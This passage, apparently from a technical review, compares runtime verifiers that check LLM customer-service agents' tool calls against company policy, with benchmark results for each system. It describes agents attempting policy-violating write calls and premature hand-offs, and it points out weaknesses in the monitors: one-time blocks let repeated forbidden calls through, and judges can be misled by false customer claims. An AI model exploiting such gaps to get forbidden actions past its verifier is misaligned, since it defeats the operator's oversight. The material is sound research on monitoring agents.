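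Khullar and colleagues also told models in new conversations either that they had written the patch or that another model had. This typically moved a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten, which suggests that merely labelling the acting agent a "reviewer" would do little if it stayed in the same conversation. The result doesn't show what happens when a model has a different job, such as checking policy with no customer to satisfy.

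Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar effect by planting errors. In a simple case, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers equally well in both positions, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often could have corrected the mistake but didn't. A self-check prompt might have some of the same effect, because it also interrupts the agent before it goes on.

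Tests with planted errors probably overstate the benefit of a fresh context, because Tsui chose errors that models can recognise. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. The models may not have known enough to catch many of the rest. A policy verifier's job is easier in one respect, because it has the rules and a list of what to look for.

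In a third study, fresh context made no clear difference. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing, then had the model that had written the pieces review them. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.26).

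However, Song's fresh reviewer couldn't see the original request, so it lacked information that PolicyGuard's verifier has. Song also excluded one same-session run because its findings might not have been raw model output, and couldn't verify the remaining same-model records.

Song also compared same-model review with review by another developer's model. One review by each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the other model, so that model may have been the better reviewer. PolicyGuard's main experiments use the same model as agent and verifier, so they may understate what a company could gain by choosing a different model as verifier.

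There is even less evidence about the effects of the verifier's role and its power to block actions. In Xiang and colleagues' hospital test, a separate judge applied access rules better than an agent with the rules in its prompt, but the test changed the context, role and authority together. In *PolicyGuide*'s ablations, giving the agent a compiled workflow without an outside verifier helped it complete one more airline task. A researcher could isolate the power to block by letting the agent overrule PolicyGuard's verdicts, or by making a self-check's verdict binding.

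### The remediation message

When PolicyGuard blocks an action, its message refers to the conversation and specifies what is missing, while ToolGuard returns a fixed error text. If the tailored message helps, the agent should recover in fewer turns, so Kang and colleagues counted agent and customer messages on action tasks. They added one turn per block to both systems' counts because PolicyGuard deletes blocked turns from the record and ToolGuard doesn't.

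An unguarded GPT 5.4 conversation averaged 19.3 turns. PolicyGuard added 3.81 turns and ToolGuard added 5.83. Across the three agents, ToolGuard added 1.5 to 2.3 times as many turns as PolicyGuard. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the messages the agent receives: ToolGuard's fixed error message leaves it to guess what to change, while PolicyGuard gives a specific instruction that it can usually follow to fix the problem in one turn.

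But PolicyGuard also blocked less often. Over the 104 action trials with GPT 5.4, it blocked 95 calls and ToolGuard blocked 161. Multiplying the added turns by the number of trials and dividing by the number of blocks gives:

PolicyGuard: 3.81 × 104 / 95 ≈ 4.2 extra turns per block

ToolGuard: 5.83 × 104 / 161 ≈ 3.8 extra turns per block

Measured this way, the tailored message saved GPT 5.4 no turns. ToolGuard blocked Sonnet 203 times on action tasks and PolicyGuard blocked it 93 times, which is again enough to explain most or all of the difference in turns. Gemini is the exception, because ToolGuard blocked it slightly less often than PolicyGuard did (150 times against 164) but still added at least one and a half times as many turns. This would happen if the fixed error messages left the agent to guess what to change.

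The number of turns is a poor measure of recovery. The policy requires the agent to ask about insurance and wait for an answer, which takes two turns, while an agent that gives up after an error uses very few. ToolGuard and PolicyGuard also block different calls, and the agent may have no way to repair some of the calls that ToolGuard blocks.

Every version of PolicyGuard that blocks a call also sends a message, so nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from the message. In the closest test, by Mou and colleagues, an agent under attack finished more of its user's tasks when it received the guard's full analysis than when it received only a safety rating. Remediation probably matters least on refusal tasks, where the agent only needs to stop, and most of PolicyGuard's gain came from those tasks. On action tasks, a message can help only if the agent can act on it. The small models that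 Sah and colleagues tested usually failed after a block even though they received the reason.

### Evidence for each component

| Component | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | GPT 5.4 passed 0 of 104 action trials without it, 27 with it and 45 with no verifier | Strong that this verifier needs dialogue to approve permitted calls; no evidence that it improves refusals |
| Policy text | Action trials passed rose from 30 to 46, and blocks fell from 60.1% to 44.1% | Weak, because the verdict rule changed too and the test used one model |
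| Checklist | Five, two and five more reliable tasks than with the raw policy, mostly refusals | Moderate for airline refusals; only one of three intervals excludes zero, and a retail test found little benefit |
| Separate judge | Six more reliable tasks, against two for a self-check | Weak; the gap is four tasks on one model, with context, role and power to block all changing together |
| Fresh context | Models rated their own code less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it | Moderate for code review, though Song found no clear effect; untested for policy checks |
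| Remediation | 3.81 extra turns with GPT 5.4, against 5.83 for ToolGuard | Weak; fewer blocks explain the gap for GPT 5.4, and no version blocks silently |

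## Experiments that move the check to other moments in the conversation

PolicyGuard checks only write calls, which the timing theorem shows is not enough in telecom. PolicyGuide, which the PolicyGuard team published in August 2026, runs its verifier each time the customer sends a message. JevAct, which IBM researchers published in October 2026, adds a check when the agent is about to give up. Both raised telecom scores considerably but had smaller or mixed effects elsewhere.

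### How PolicyGuide follows a request

PolicyGuide starts from a flowchart-like workflow graph, which GPT 5.4 writes from the policy once for each domain. Each node is a step, such as asking for the customer's ID, looking up an order or getting a confirmation, and has a written condition for when the step is complete. A write call has its own authorisation node, which comes after all the steps the policy requires before that call. The airline graph has 158 nodes, the retail graph 104 and the telecom graph 127.

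GPT 5.4 drafts the graph in parts and then reviews it for missing rules and for conditions that the policy doesn't contain. Ordinary code checks that the parts connect and that every write tool has an authorisation node. The only tool found without one was a telecom tool that disables roaming. The policy only mentions enabling roaming, so it was correct to leave that tool locked. The researchers compared each finished graph with its policy by hand but did not edit it.

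During a conversation, the verifier runs before the agent answers each customer message. It reads the policy, the graph, the conversation and a record of every open request. It then does three things in a single response:

1. It updates the list of requests. A new request starts at the graph's entry, a continuing one keeps its place, and an abandoned one drops off the list.
2. It moves each request forward from its stored node, citing evidence that each condition holds, and stops at the first step that is not complete.
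3. It writes guidance on that step, which the program gives to the agent before the agent replies.

Like PolicyGuard's verifier, it takes facts from tool results and consent from the customer's messages.

Ordinary code stores where each request stands between calls, so the verifier doesn't have to keep track. The code also keeps a list of the write tools the agent may currently use. If the agent calls a write tool that isn't on the list, the code removes the call and runs the verifier again.

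This block works only once per customer message. To test it, the researchers replayed 13 saved points in airline conversations and forced the agent to repeat the blocked call one, three or ten times. All 182 repeats went through. But the program blocked all 39 repeats of unauthorised attempts to transfer the customer to human staff.

### A phone with no service

In one telecom task that Barres and colleagues published, customer John Smith's phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The task starts with airplane mode on and the SIM card unseated. The table reconstructs how PolicyGuide's rules would apply, using the customer's replies from a published conversation and the order of steps in the support manual.

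| Customer's message | First incomplete step | Guidance to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The phone shows "No Service" | Identify the customer | Ask for a phone number or customer ID |
| Gives his name and phone number | Check the phone's connection | Look up the account, then ask him to check the phone's status |
| Airplane mode is on and there is no signal | Turn off airplane mode | Ask him to turn it off and check again |
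| It is off, but there is still no signal | Check the SIM card | Ask him to check the SIM status |
| The phone doesn't recognise the SIM | Reinsert the SIM | Ask him to remove and reinsert it |
| The phone has full signal | None | Confirm that the problem is solved |

The agent's only tool call in the published conversation is the account lookup, so PolicyGuard's verifier would never run. If the agent tried to transfer the customer after the airplane-mode repair failed, PolicyGuide would stop the transfer because the SIM check was still incomplete.

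The verifier still needs judgment to follow the graph. The manual has instructions for a SIM that is missing, locked or active, but this phone reports that the SIM is "invalid or not recognized", so the verifier has to work out that reinserting it is the right repair. If the customer also mentioned an overdue bill, the verifier would open a second request, and the code would store that request's position in the graph separately.

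Other requests take longer. Fixing lost service takes an average of 2.3 actions, mobile data 4.3 and picture messages 6.0, with a maximum of 12. When Barres and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, their success rate fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. A stored position should help most in these conversations, where an agent can easily lose track of what it has already tried.

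### PolicyGuide's scores in three domains

*PolicyGuide* compares the system with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard. GPT 5.4 was both the agent and the verifier, and each task ran four times. These are the pass^4 scores:

| Domain | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | PolicyGuide's gain over PolicyGuard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 | 0.040 (−0.080 to 0.160) |
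| Retail (114 tasks) | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 | 0.009 (−0.096 to 0.114) |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 | 0.412 (0.298 to 0.526) |

The agent reliably passed 50 more tasks with PolicyGuide than with PolicyGuard, and telecom accounts for 47 of them. The gains of two tasks in airline and one in retail could easily be due to chance. A pooled test across the three domains strongly favours PolicyGuide, but that result mostly reflects telecom.

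The results look different when split by kind of task, using the labels in *PolicyGuide*:

| Tasks passed in all four trials | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline refusal, of 24 | 18 | 24 | 22 |
| Airline action, of 26 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Retail refusal, of 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Retail action, of 107 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Telecom refusal, of 43 | 19 | 21 | 31 |
| Telecom action, of 71 | 3 | 2 | 39 |

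On airline tasks, PolicyGuide was slightly worse than PolicyGuard at refusals and better at permitted changes. It passed 94 of 96 individual refusal trials, so the two tasks it lost each failed only once in four trials. The cause may be that PolicyGuide blocks a write call only once and lets a repeated call through, whereas PolicyGuard checks the repeated call again. The paper doesn't trace these two failures.

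The four extra action tasks matter more, because GPT 5.4 gained none with PolicyGuard. A verifier that gives feedback only when it blocks a call can't help an agent that never attempts the right call. PolicyGuide's guidance can include the exact arguments for a booking or change, taken from the records, so it also helps the agent complete the task.

The researchers reused the GPT 5.4 graph with two other airline agents, each paired with a verifier that ran on the same model as the agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably passed 34 tasks, four more than with PolicyGuard. It passed 12 action tasks, up from six, but two fewer refusal tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 39 tasks with either system.

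The telecom domain suits a workflow graph unusually well. Barres and colleagues had language models write the support manual from the tasks and their solutions, so the manual covers the faults that the tasks contain. GPT 5.4 then wrote the graph, with instructions to include every cause listed in the manual. An agent that works through such a graph will usually reach the right repair. Real support manuals are less complete and omit some of the faults that phones develop.

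### Removing the graph or the outside verifier

PolicyGuide differs from PolicyGuard in more than timing, so the researchers tested two reduced versions. One put the graph in the acting agent's prompt and removed the outside verifier, along with the stored positions, the guidance and the block on write calls. The other kept the verifier and ran it at the same moments, but gave it the raw policy instead of the graph. These are the numbers of tasks that GPT 5.4 passed in all four trials, with the smaller test sets for retail and telecom:

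| Domain | No check | Graph in agent's prompt | Verifier with raw policy | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, of 50 | 23 | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| Retail, of 40 | 23 | 14 | 23 | 29 |
| Telecom, of 40 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 27 |

Giving the agent the graph helped little and caused it to lose nine retail tasks, all action tasks. Earlier, Barres and colleagues had also found only a slight improvement for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini when they rewrote the telecom manual as explicit workflows. The workflow manual made results worse when the agent already had the correct sequence of tool calls.

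The raw-policy version is the best evidence on timing. It checked telecom conversations at every customer message, yet the agent passed only 14 tasks in all four trials, one more than with PolicyGuard on the same test set. Timing appears to help more when each trial is counted separately. The agent succeeded in 79 of 160 telecom trials with no check, 88 with PolicyGuard, 104 with the raw-policy verifier and 142 with PolicyGuide. The earlier checks seem to have helped, but more than half of PolicyGuide's gain over no check came with the graph.

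Nearly all of the extra telecom tasks solved with the graph were action tasks, where the number solved rose from 1 to 13 of 19. One likely reason is that a verifier without a graph has to work out its place in a long manual again at every message. The raw-policy version carried over some notes from earlier checks, but it had no node to resume from. Removing the graph also removes the stored position, so the comparison can't show how much either contributes alone.

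The retail result is less convincing. PolicyGuide completed six more tasks than the unguarded agent on the 40-task test set but only two more on all 114, so the gain on the smaller set seems inflated.

The paper does not include a version that uses the graph but runs only when the agent proposes a write call. Testing one would show what the additional checks contribute once the verifier has a good representation of the policy.

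### Comparison with a workflow controller

Another way to keep an agent to a procedure is to describe the procedure as a set of nodes with preconditions, as *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does. In its hospital example, an agent must check that the hospital exists before checking the department, and must submit a booking before telling the patient its result. The preconditions cover replies as well as tool calls. If the patient says "Just tell me the result of the appointment" before the agent has booked anything, the program rejects an answer that claims a result.

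FlowAgent uses fixed rules instead of a second language model, and applies them at two moments. Before the agent decides what to do, the program shows it which steps are unavailable. After the agent proposes a step, the program rejects the step if its preconditions aren't met.

Shi and colleagues tested older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B. FlowAgent helped most when customers changed their minds, skipped ahead or went off topic. With GPT-4o on the researchers' own dataset, it succeeded in 32.0% of such conversations, against 18.2% for the best prompt-only version. In ordinary conversations its lead was smaller, 67.7% to 62.5%, and on one public dataset it came second.

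They also removed the two kinds of check one after the other. Success on their own dataset fell from 57.3% to 55.7% without the rejections, and to 43.8% without either the rejections or the advance guidance. The guidance also mattered more on a second dataset, but the rejections mattered far more on a third. The full system's scores in this test match neither set of main results, so the test probably used different conditions.

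For a direct comparison, PolicyGuide's researchers converted their telecom graph into FlowAgent's format. On the 40 test tasks, GPT 5.4 had these results:

| System | Tasks passed in all four trials | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 0.250 |
| PolicyGuard | 13 | 0.325 |
| FlowAgent | 14 | 0.350 |
| PolicyGuide | 27 | 0.675 |

The graph's content was the same in both workflow systems, so it can't explain PolicyGuide's lead by itself, and the systems differed in many other ways. The FlowAgent version had controllers for the order of the agent's tool calls and for repeated calls, but many telecom steps take place on the customer's phone. PolicyGuide also used a second language model throughout the conversation. In addition, PolicyGuide's developers set up the comparison themselves, using a graph they had designed for their verifier.

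### JevAct's two checks

JevAct, described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), checks less often than PolicyGuide because it examines only write calls and hand-offs. A hand-off is a transfer to human staff or a message telling the customer that nothing more can be done.

Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the policy into three things for each write tool: a list of yes-or-no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and a Python function that checks the records. For a cancellation, the function can calculate how long ago the customer booked, and the questions cover things like whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about cancelling. The rule allows the call if any of the policy's grounds for cancellation applies and all the other requirements are met.

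A separate 27-billion-parameter model, Kev-27B, answers the questions. It reads the conversation and returns only a probability for each possible answer, which takes less computation than writing an explanation.

JevAct counts an answer as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or lower. If Kev gives a 30% chance that the customer confirmed a booking, JevAct counts the confirmation as present. PolicyGuard's instructions are stricter, since its verifier must mark a step as unmet if it never took place. JevAct's threshold should prevent many false blocks but let more violations through.

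The hand-off check uses a list of troubleshooting steps for each type of problem. Kev estimates which problem the customer has and whether the agent has settled each step. A step is open if Kev gives at least a 50% chance that the problem requires it and at most a 50% chance that the agent has settled it. If any step is open and the customer hasn't said the problem is fixed, JevAct discards the hand-off and tells the agent which steps remain.

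The wording of the checklist mattered. At first, the compiler treated "enable roaming" as settled if the customer was not travelling, so it looked settled even when nobody had asked about travel. After the researchers added an instruction that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out, the compiler produced a separate step in which the agent asks whether the customer is travelling.

JevAct gives an agent up to two chances to revise a write call and one to revise a hand-off. After that, the agent's next proposal runs unchecked. This prevents JevAct from trapping an agent in a loop, but like PolicyGuide's one-time block, it can't stop an agent that keeps proposing the same forbidden change.

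### JevAct's results with eleven agents

The researchers tested eleven agents in all, though not every agent on every benchmark, and ran each task three times. The table gives pass^3, the share of tasks that an agent passed in all three runs, without and with JevAct:

| Agent | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0% → 46.0% | 11.4% → 17.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 19.3% → 31.6% |
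| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% → 76.0% | 39.5% → 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 74.6% → 82.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.0% → 44.0% | 28.1% → 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.0% → 50.0% | 28.9% → 51.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0% → 76.0% | 57.9% → 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0% → 66.0% | 53.5% → 68.4% |

All eight agents improved on telecom, by an average of 16.9 points, or 13.4 excluding Opus 4.6. Even Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, reliably passed nine more of the 114 tasks with JevAct. Without JevAct, it had already solved 99.1% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, so JevAct mainly made it more consistent. By contrast, JevAct raised the share of tasks GPT-4.1 solved at least once from 45.6% to 83.3%, but GPT-4.1 still solved few of them in every run.

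On airline tasks, four agents improved and two got worse, with an average gain of three points. JevAct checked only write calls on these tasks. The researchers had turned off the hand-off check because, in offline tests, it flagged 26% of hand-offs in conversations that the agent otherwise handled correctly.

Three more agents, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Gemma 4 31B, were tested only on the third benchmark. It has 800 multi-turn function-calling exercises from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and no policy to check against, so JevAct used two generic checks, one of which was whether the user had asked for a change. All nine agents tested on this benchmark improved in pass^3, by 0.1 to 9.6 points, but for five of them the number of tasks solved at least once fell.

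The telecom result has a serious weakness. The gain disappeared when gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, the customer model in the main tests. Pass^3 changed by −1.8 points, with an interval from −7.9 to 4.4. The benefit evidently depends on how the customer responds when the agent resumes troubleshooting.

The researchers also revised the hand-off checklist after reviewing telecom results, and dropped seven steps that had caused too many false alarms in development runs on 74 of the tasks. The main scores cover all 114 tasks, including those 74, so performance on new requests could be lower.

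### Which parts of JevAct helped

The paper separates the parts of the write check on airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a single run per task:

| Version | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No check | 50.0% |
| Full write check | 72.0% |
| Compiled code only | 68.0% |
| Kev-27B's questions only | 57.1% |
| Smaller Kev-9B as judge | 58.0% |
| One revision instead of two | 68.0% |
| Flag every write call once | 50.0% |

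Compiled code gave most of the improvement, and the decision model added four points, or two tasks. Flagging every call without judging it gave GPT-4.1 no benefit, so a second chance alone doesn't explain its gain. But single runs are noisy. The Kev-9B version included the same compiled code as the code-only version, yet scored ten points lower.

In a larger test with three runs per task and gpt-oss-120b as the customer, GPT-4.1's pass^3 rose from 26% to 28% when the program flagged every write call, and to 40% with the full check. With gpt-oss-120b as the acting agent, pass^3 rose from 32% to 42% when the program flagged every call, and random flags worked as well as the full check. For that agent, the chance to reconsider seems to have mattered more than the check's verdict.

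The choice of judge made little difference on airline tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate on single attempts was 53.3% without a check and between 67.3% and 72.0% with five different judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 itself. Kev-27B tied for best at 72.0% but scored 65.3% in another batch of runs with the same agent, so the differences between judges are within the variation between batches. Kev-27B's clearer advantage is its low cost.

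The judge was cautious in a replay of 260 airline write calls, of which 101 were wrong. At the 0.05 threshold, Kev-27B caught 32 of the wrong calls and raised two false alarms among the 159 correct ones. It could not have caught 42 of the wrong calls, which broke none of the compiled questions because the policy permitted them, even though they were not what the customer wanted. The smallest judge, Kev-0.8B, caught none of the wrong calls. Even so, all five airline agents that the researchers tested with it succeeded more often than with no check, which again suggests that the compiled code accounted for much of the improvement.

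In the telecom tests of judge size, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass^3 was 68.4% with Kev-27B but 94.7% with the smaller Kev-9B, and Opus 4.6 also did better with Kev-9B. To find out why, the researchers gave both judges the same 609 hand-offs. The judges made the same decision in 97.0% of cases, so their verdicts can't account for a 26-point difference. Some other variation between the batches of runs must have been large, possibly larger than the average gain in the main results. Agents still did better with either judge than with none, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

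### Checks on writes and checks on giving up

The telecom results fit the timing theorem. GPT 5.4 reliably completed one more of the 114 tasks with a check on write calls alone, and 48 more with PolicyGuide. JevAct improved all eight agents in its main tests. In airline and retail, where most rules can be checked as late as the write call, PolicyGuide's extra checks improved little on PolicyGuard's results.

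No experiment changed only the moment of the check. PolicyGuide also added a graph, stored positions, detailed guidance and many more verifier calls. JevAct's telecom version combined the write check and the hand-off check, and the researchers never ran either one alone. PolicyGuard's small telecom gain suggests that the hand-off check accounted for most of JevAct's gain, but PolicyGuard used a different agent, judge and prompt.

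Both systems also make it harder for the agent to give up. JevAct sends back early hand-offs, and PolicyGuide's block on unauthorised transfers is its only block that still applies when the agent retries. This may explain much of both systems' gains on the telecom tasks. The manual covers the faults in these tasks, so an agent that keeps troubleshooting has a good chance of passing.

The replay of hand-offs supports this explanation. Kev-27B named only 319 of the 533 repairs that the customers still needed, and it named 193 of the 245 repairs that they didn't need. Judgments this inaccurate could still raise scores if the main benefit is that the agent goes back to the manual. A control that sent back every hand-off once, without judging it, would test this. The researchers ran that control for write calls but not for hand-offs.

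## Experiments with compiled code in place of a language-model verifier

Compiled code accounted for most of GPT-4.1's improvement with JevAct on airline tasks, and other teams have used code alone to decide whether an action follows the policy. Such checks can run in microseconds, but someone has to translate the policy into code first, and the translation can change what the rules mean.

### From a policy sentence to Python

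IBM's ToolGuard translates a policy into code once, before the agent is deployed. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with an airline's cancellation rules. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, a customer with an economy or basic economy ticket needs travel insurance to cancel. The customer must also explicitly confirm the cancellation.

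A language model first lists the rules that apply to each tool, with the policy sentences behind them and examples of calls that follow or break each rule. A model then writes a small Python function for each rule, and the guard for a tool runs all of that tool's functions. A simplified guard for the cancellation rules might look like this:

```python
def guard_cancel_reservation(args, history, api):
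    r = api.get_reservation_details(args.reservation_id)
    recent = hours_since(r.created_at) <= 24
    airline_cancelled = any_flight_cancelled(r.flights, api)
    insured = r.insurance == "yes"
    business = r.cabin == "business"
    if not (recent or airline_cancelled or insured or business):
        raise PolicyViolation("This ticket cannot be cancelled.")
```

Every condition is false for an economy ticket bought three days ago without insurance, on a flight that is still operating, so the guard blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation of the broken rule.

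The model turns its examples into tests before it writes the functions. For example, to test a booking for three passengers when only two seats are left, it creates a flight record with two seats. It then rewrites each function until all the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

The sketch leaves out the customer's confirmation. In ToolGuard's original design, each guard receives the message history, the call's arguments and access to read-only tools, although Kang and colleagues describe ToolGuard as a guard that never reads the dialogue. Zwerdling and colleagues give consent as an example of what the history is for. Even with the history, Python code can easily check for an earlier tool call or the word "yes", but it can't determine whether "yes, but make it Friday" agrees to the call.

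The line about insurance is also too lenient, because the airline's insurance covers only some reasons for cancelling, and the customer gives the reason in conversation.

Zwerdling and colleagues ran the generated guards through 61 hand-written tests covering the six write tools. On average, guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from a hand-made list of rules passed 82% of the tests, and guards it wrote from a list GPT-4o had extracted passed 75%. Tests of permitted calls failed more often than tests of violations, because faulty code tended to stop before approving the call. Bugs in these guards are therefore likely to block legitimate customers' requests.

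They also ran an agent ten times on each of 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. With ToolGuard, its average success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks it passed all ten times rose from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that number only to 6. Since every task called for a refusal, the test could not detect false blocks. False blocks appeared in Kang and colleagues' later comparison, where three agents lost more successes on action tasks with ToolGuard than they gained on refusal tasks.

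### The same rule as a logical constraint

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) express the policy in logic instead. They use Z3, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. When the agent proposes a cancellation, GPT-4o reads the conversation and fills in the facts, such as how old the booking is. The checker adds the statement that the cancellation is allowed and gives everything to Z3. If the statements are consistent, the call runs. If not, the checker blocks the call and sends the agent the smallest set of conflicting statements as an explanation.

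Their attempts to translate the policy show how a rule can lose its meaning. Asking a language model for the logic directly produced code full of errors. Sending Z3's error messages back to the model fixed the errors, but the resulting 50 to 60 lines left out many rules. Amazon's automated reasoning tool then produced about 600 lines, which a language-model judge estimated to cover 95% of the policy. For recent bookings, however, its version amounted to

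within_24h → cancel_allowed

This means that a recent booking can be cancelled, and it leaves open what happens to older ones. For the three-day-old ticket, Z3 can set "cancel_allowed" to true without contradicting anything, so the forbidden cancellation goes through. A human reader assumes that a rule permitting cancellation in certain cases forbids it in all others. In logic, the rule has to run in both directions:

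cancel_allowed ↔ (within_24h ∨ airline_cancelled ∨ insured ∨ business)

where ∨ means "or". With this version the same ticket produces a contradiction, and the checker blocks the call.

Winston and colleagues repaired such rules by hand, partly by running the benchmark and looking for calls that the checker had wrongly allowed. The final rules were therefore tuned partly on the test tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and four trials per airline task, the share of invalid write calls fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct write calls. Overall success rose only slightly but became more consistent. With the checker, it dropped by 26% between one attempt and four, compared with 40% without it.

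The remaining 29% is high for a method based on proof. Z3 reasons exactly, but it starts from facts that GPT-4o extracted. If a customer falsely claims that the airline cancelled the flight and GPT-4o records this as a fact, the refund will pass the check.

### Four hand-written gates

The most detailed test of plain code used four short checks that people had written by hand. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call them gates. Each one reads the database and the proposed call:

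- A cancellation gate applies the rules on fare class, timing, insurance and flown flights.
- A baggage gate blocks the removal of bags and wrong charges for free ones.
- A passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- A fourth gate blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't yet opened.

The researchers ran GPT-4o mini, a cheap older model, on the corrected version of the 50 airline tasks, five times each with and without the gates. It succeeded in 74 of 250 trials without the gates and 105 of 250 with them, a rise from 29.6% to 42.0% (95% interval for the gain: 4.0 to 21.2 points). The share of tasks it passed all five times rose from 8% to 26%. With 15 new random seeds per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so luck in the first set of runs doesn't explain the gain. However, these were the same tasks the researchers had used to develop the gates.

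A gate can only help in conversations where it blocks something. To test this, the researchers separated the tasks on which at least one gate fired from the rest:

| Tasks | Successes without gates | Successes with gates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 where a gate fired | 18 of 130 | 43 of 130 | 19.2 points |
| 24 where none fired | 56 of 120 | 62 of 120 | 5.0 points |

Weighted by the number of tasks, the two gains add up to the total:

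(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points

The 2.4 points can't come from the gates, because no gate intervened on those tasks. They are probably chance variation, and 10 points is a fairer estimate of the gates' effect.

Reddy and colleagues also judged whether each block was correct by checking whether the benchmark's reference solution makes the blocked call. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which they left out of the main set.

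| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 |

The results of removing individual gates look too noisy to show exactly how much each one contributed to the gain. The paper attributes almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate, which made 161 of the 257 correct blocks and was the only gate whose removal made results worse. But removing it lowered the score by just two points, far less than the total gain, and removing the passenger gate, which never made a mistake, apparently raised it by four. The baggage gate's record is clearer, since 40 of its 42 blocks stopped calls that the reference solution makes, and its code would repeat that mistake for every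 customer in the same position.

The gates helped on a task in which the customer misleads the agent about the facts to get a forbidden cancellation. Across several settings with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, the agent passed 16 of 16 trials with the gates and at most 1 of 16 without them. In all five trials of another task, the gates blocked forbidden calls, but GPT-4o mini kept proposing them until it failed.

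The stronger GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%. Its successes rose from 30 to 60 of 90 trials on the 18 tasks where gates fired, and fell from 123 to 119 of 160 on the others. The researchers ran this test only once, and the lower end of the interval for the gain is 0.4 points.

The gates added nothing where the tools already enforced the rules. The retail shop's cancellation tool, for example, returns an error if an order is no longer pending. On eight retail tasks, a set of gates reduced successes from 40 to 37 of 64 trials, mostly because a coding error blocked corrected second attempts. On 200 function-calling exercises with no policy, a simple gate never fired.

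The choice of tasks also has a large effect. On eight airline tasks with many violations, the same gates gained 30 points. This is a reason for caution about the results for FORGE, a system first circulated as PCAS. FORGE expresses the policy in the logic language Datalog and tracks which messages and tool results led to each action. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that it raised successes from 52 to 88 of 90 trials, but on only six selected airline and retail tasks.

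### Gates on calls and gates on stages

Code can also control an agent by dividing the conversation into stages and offering only certain tools in each. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, compared this approach with a gate on the calls themselves. They used 97 simulated banking tasks in which the agent must verify the customer's identity before changing anything. These are the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro when it had all the documents it needed:

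| Control | Tasks with a write call before verification | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Stages | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Gate on write calls | 0% (0 of 467 calls) | 49.0% |

The stages failed to prevent early write calls because the program had to infer which stage the conversation was in, and a wrong inference made the write tools available too soon. The gate intercepted every write call until a verification call had succeeded, so it did not need to infer the stage.

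The zero violations follow directly from the rule, so the more informative result is that task success held up. This was an easy test, though, because DeepSeek had broken the rule in only about four tasks without the gate. Claude Haiku 4.5 made early write calls in 41.7% of tasks, but Lim and colleagues didn't test the gate on it. An agent stopped that often might have more trouble recovering.

### Defects in compiled rules

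Hand-written gates take an engineer's time for every policy. In NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' own system, a language model extracts the rules, and ordinary code checks them before they can block anything. People write a fixed list of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and the code that tests each one. The model can only match policy sentences to these conditions and to tools.

Many of the rules it extracted would not have worked. The researchers extracted rules five times for each policy, which gave 79 candidates for the airline and 53 for retail:

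| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the very tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to all tools without good reason | 11 | 2 |

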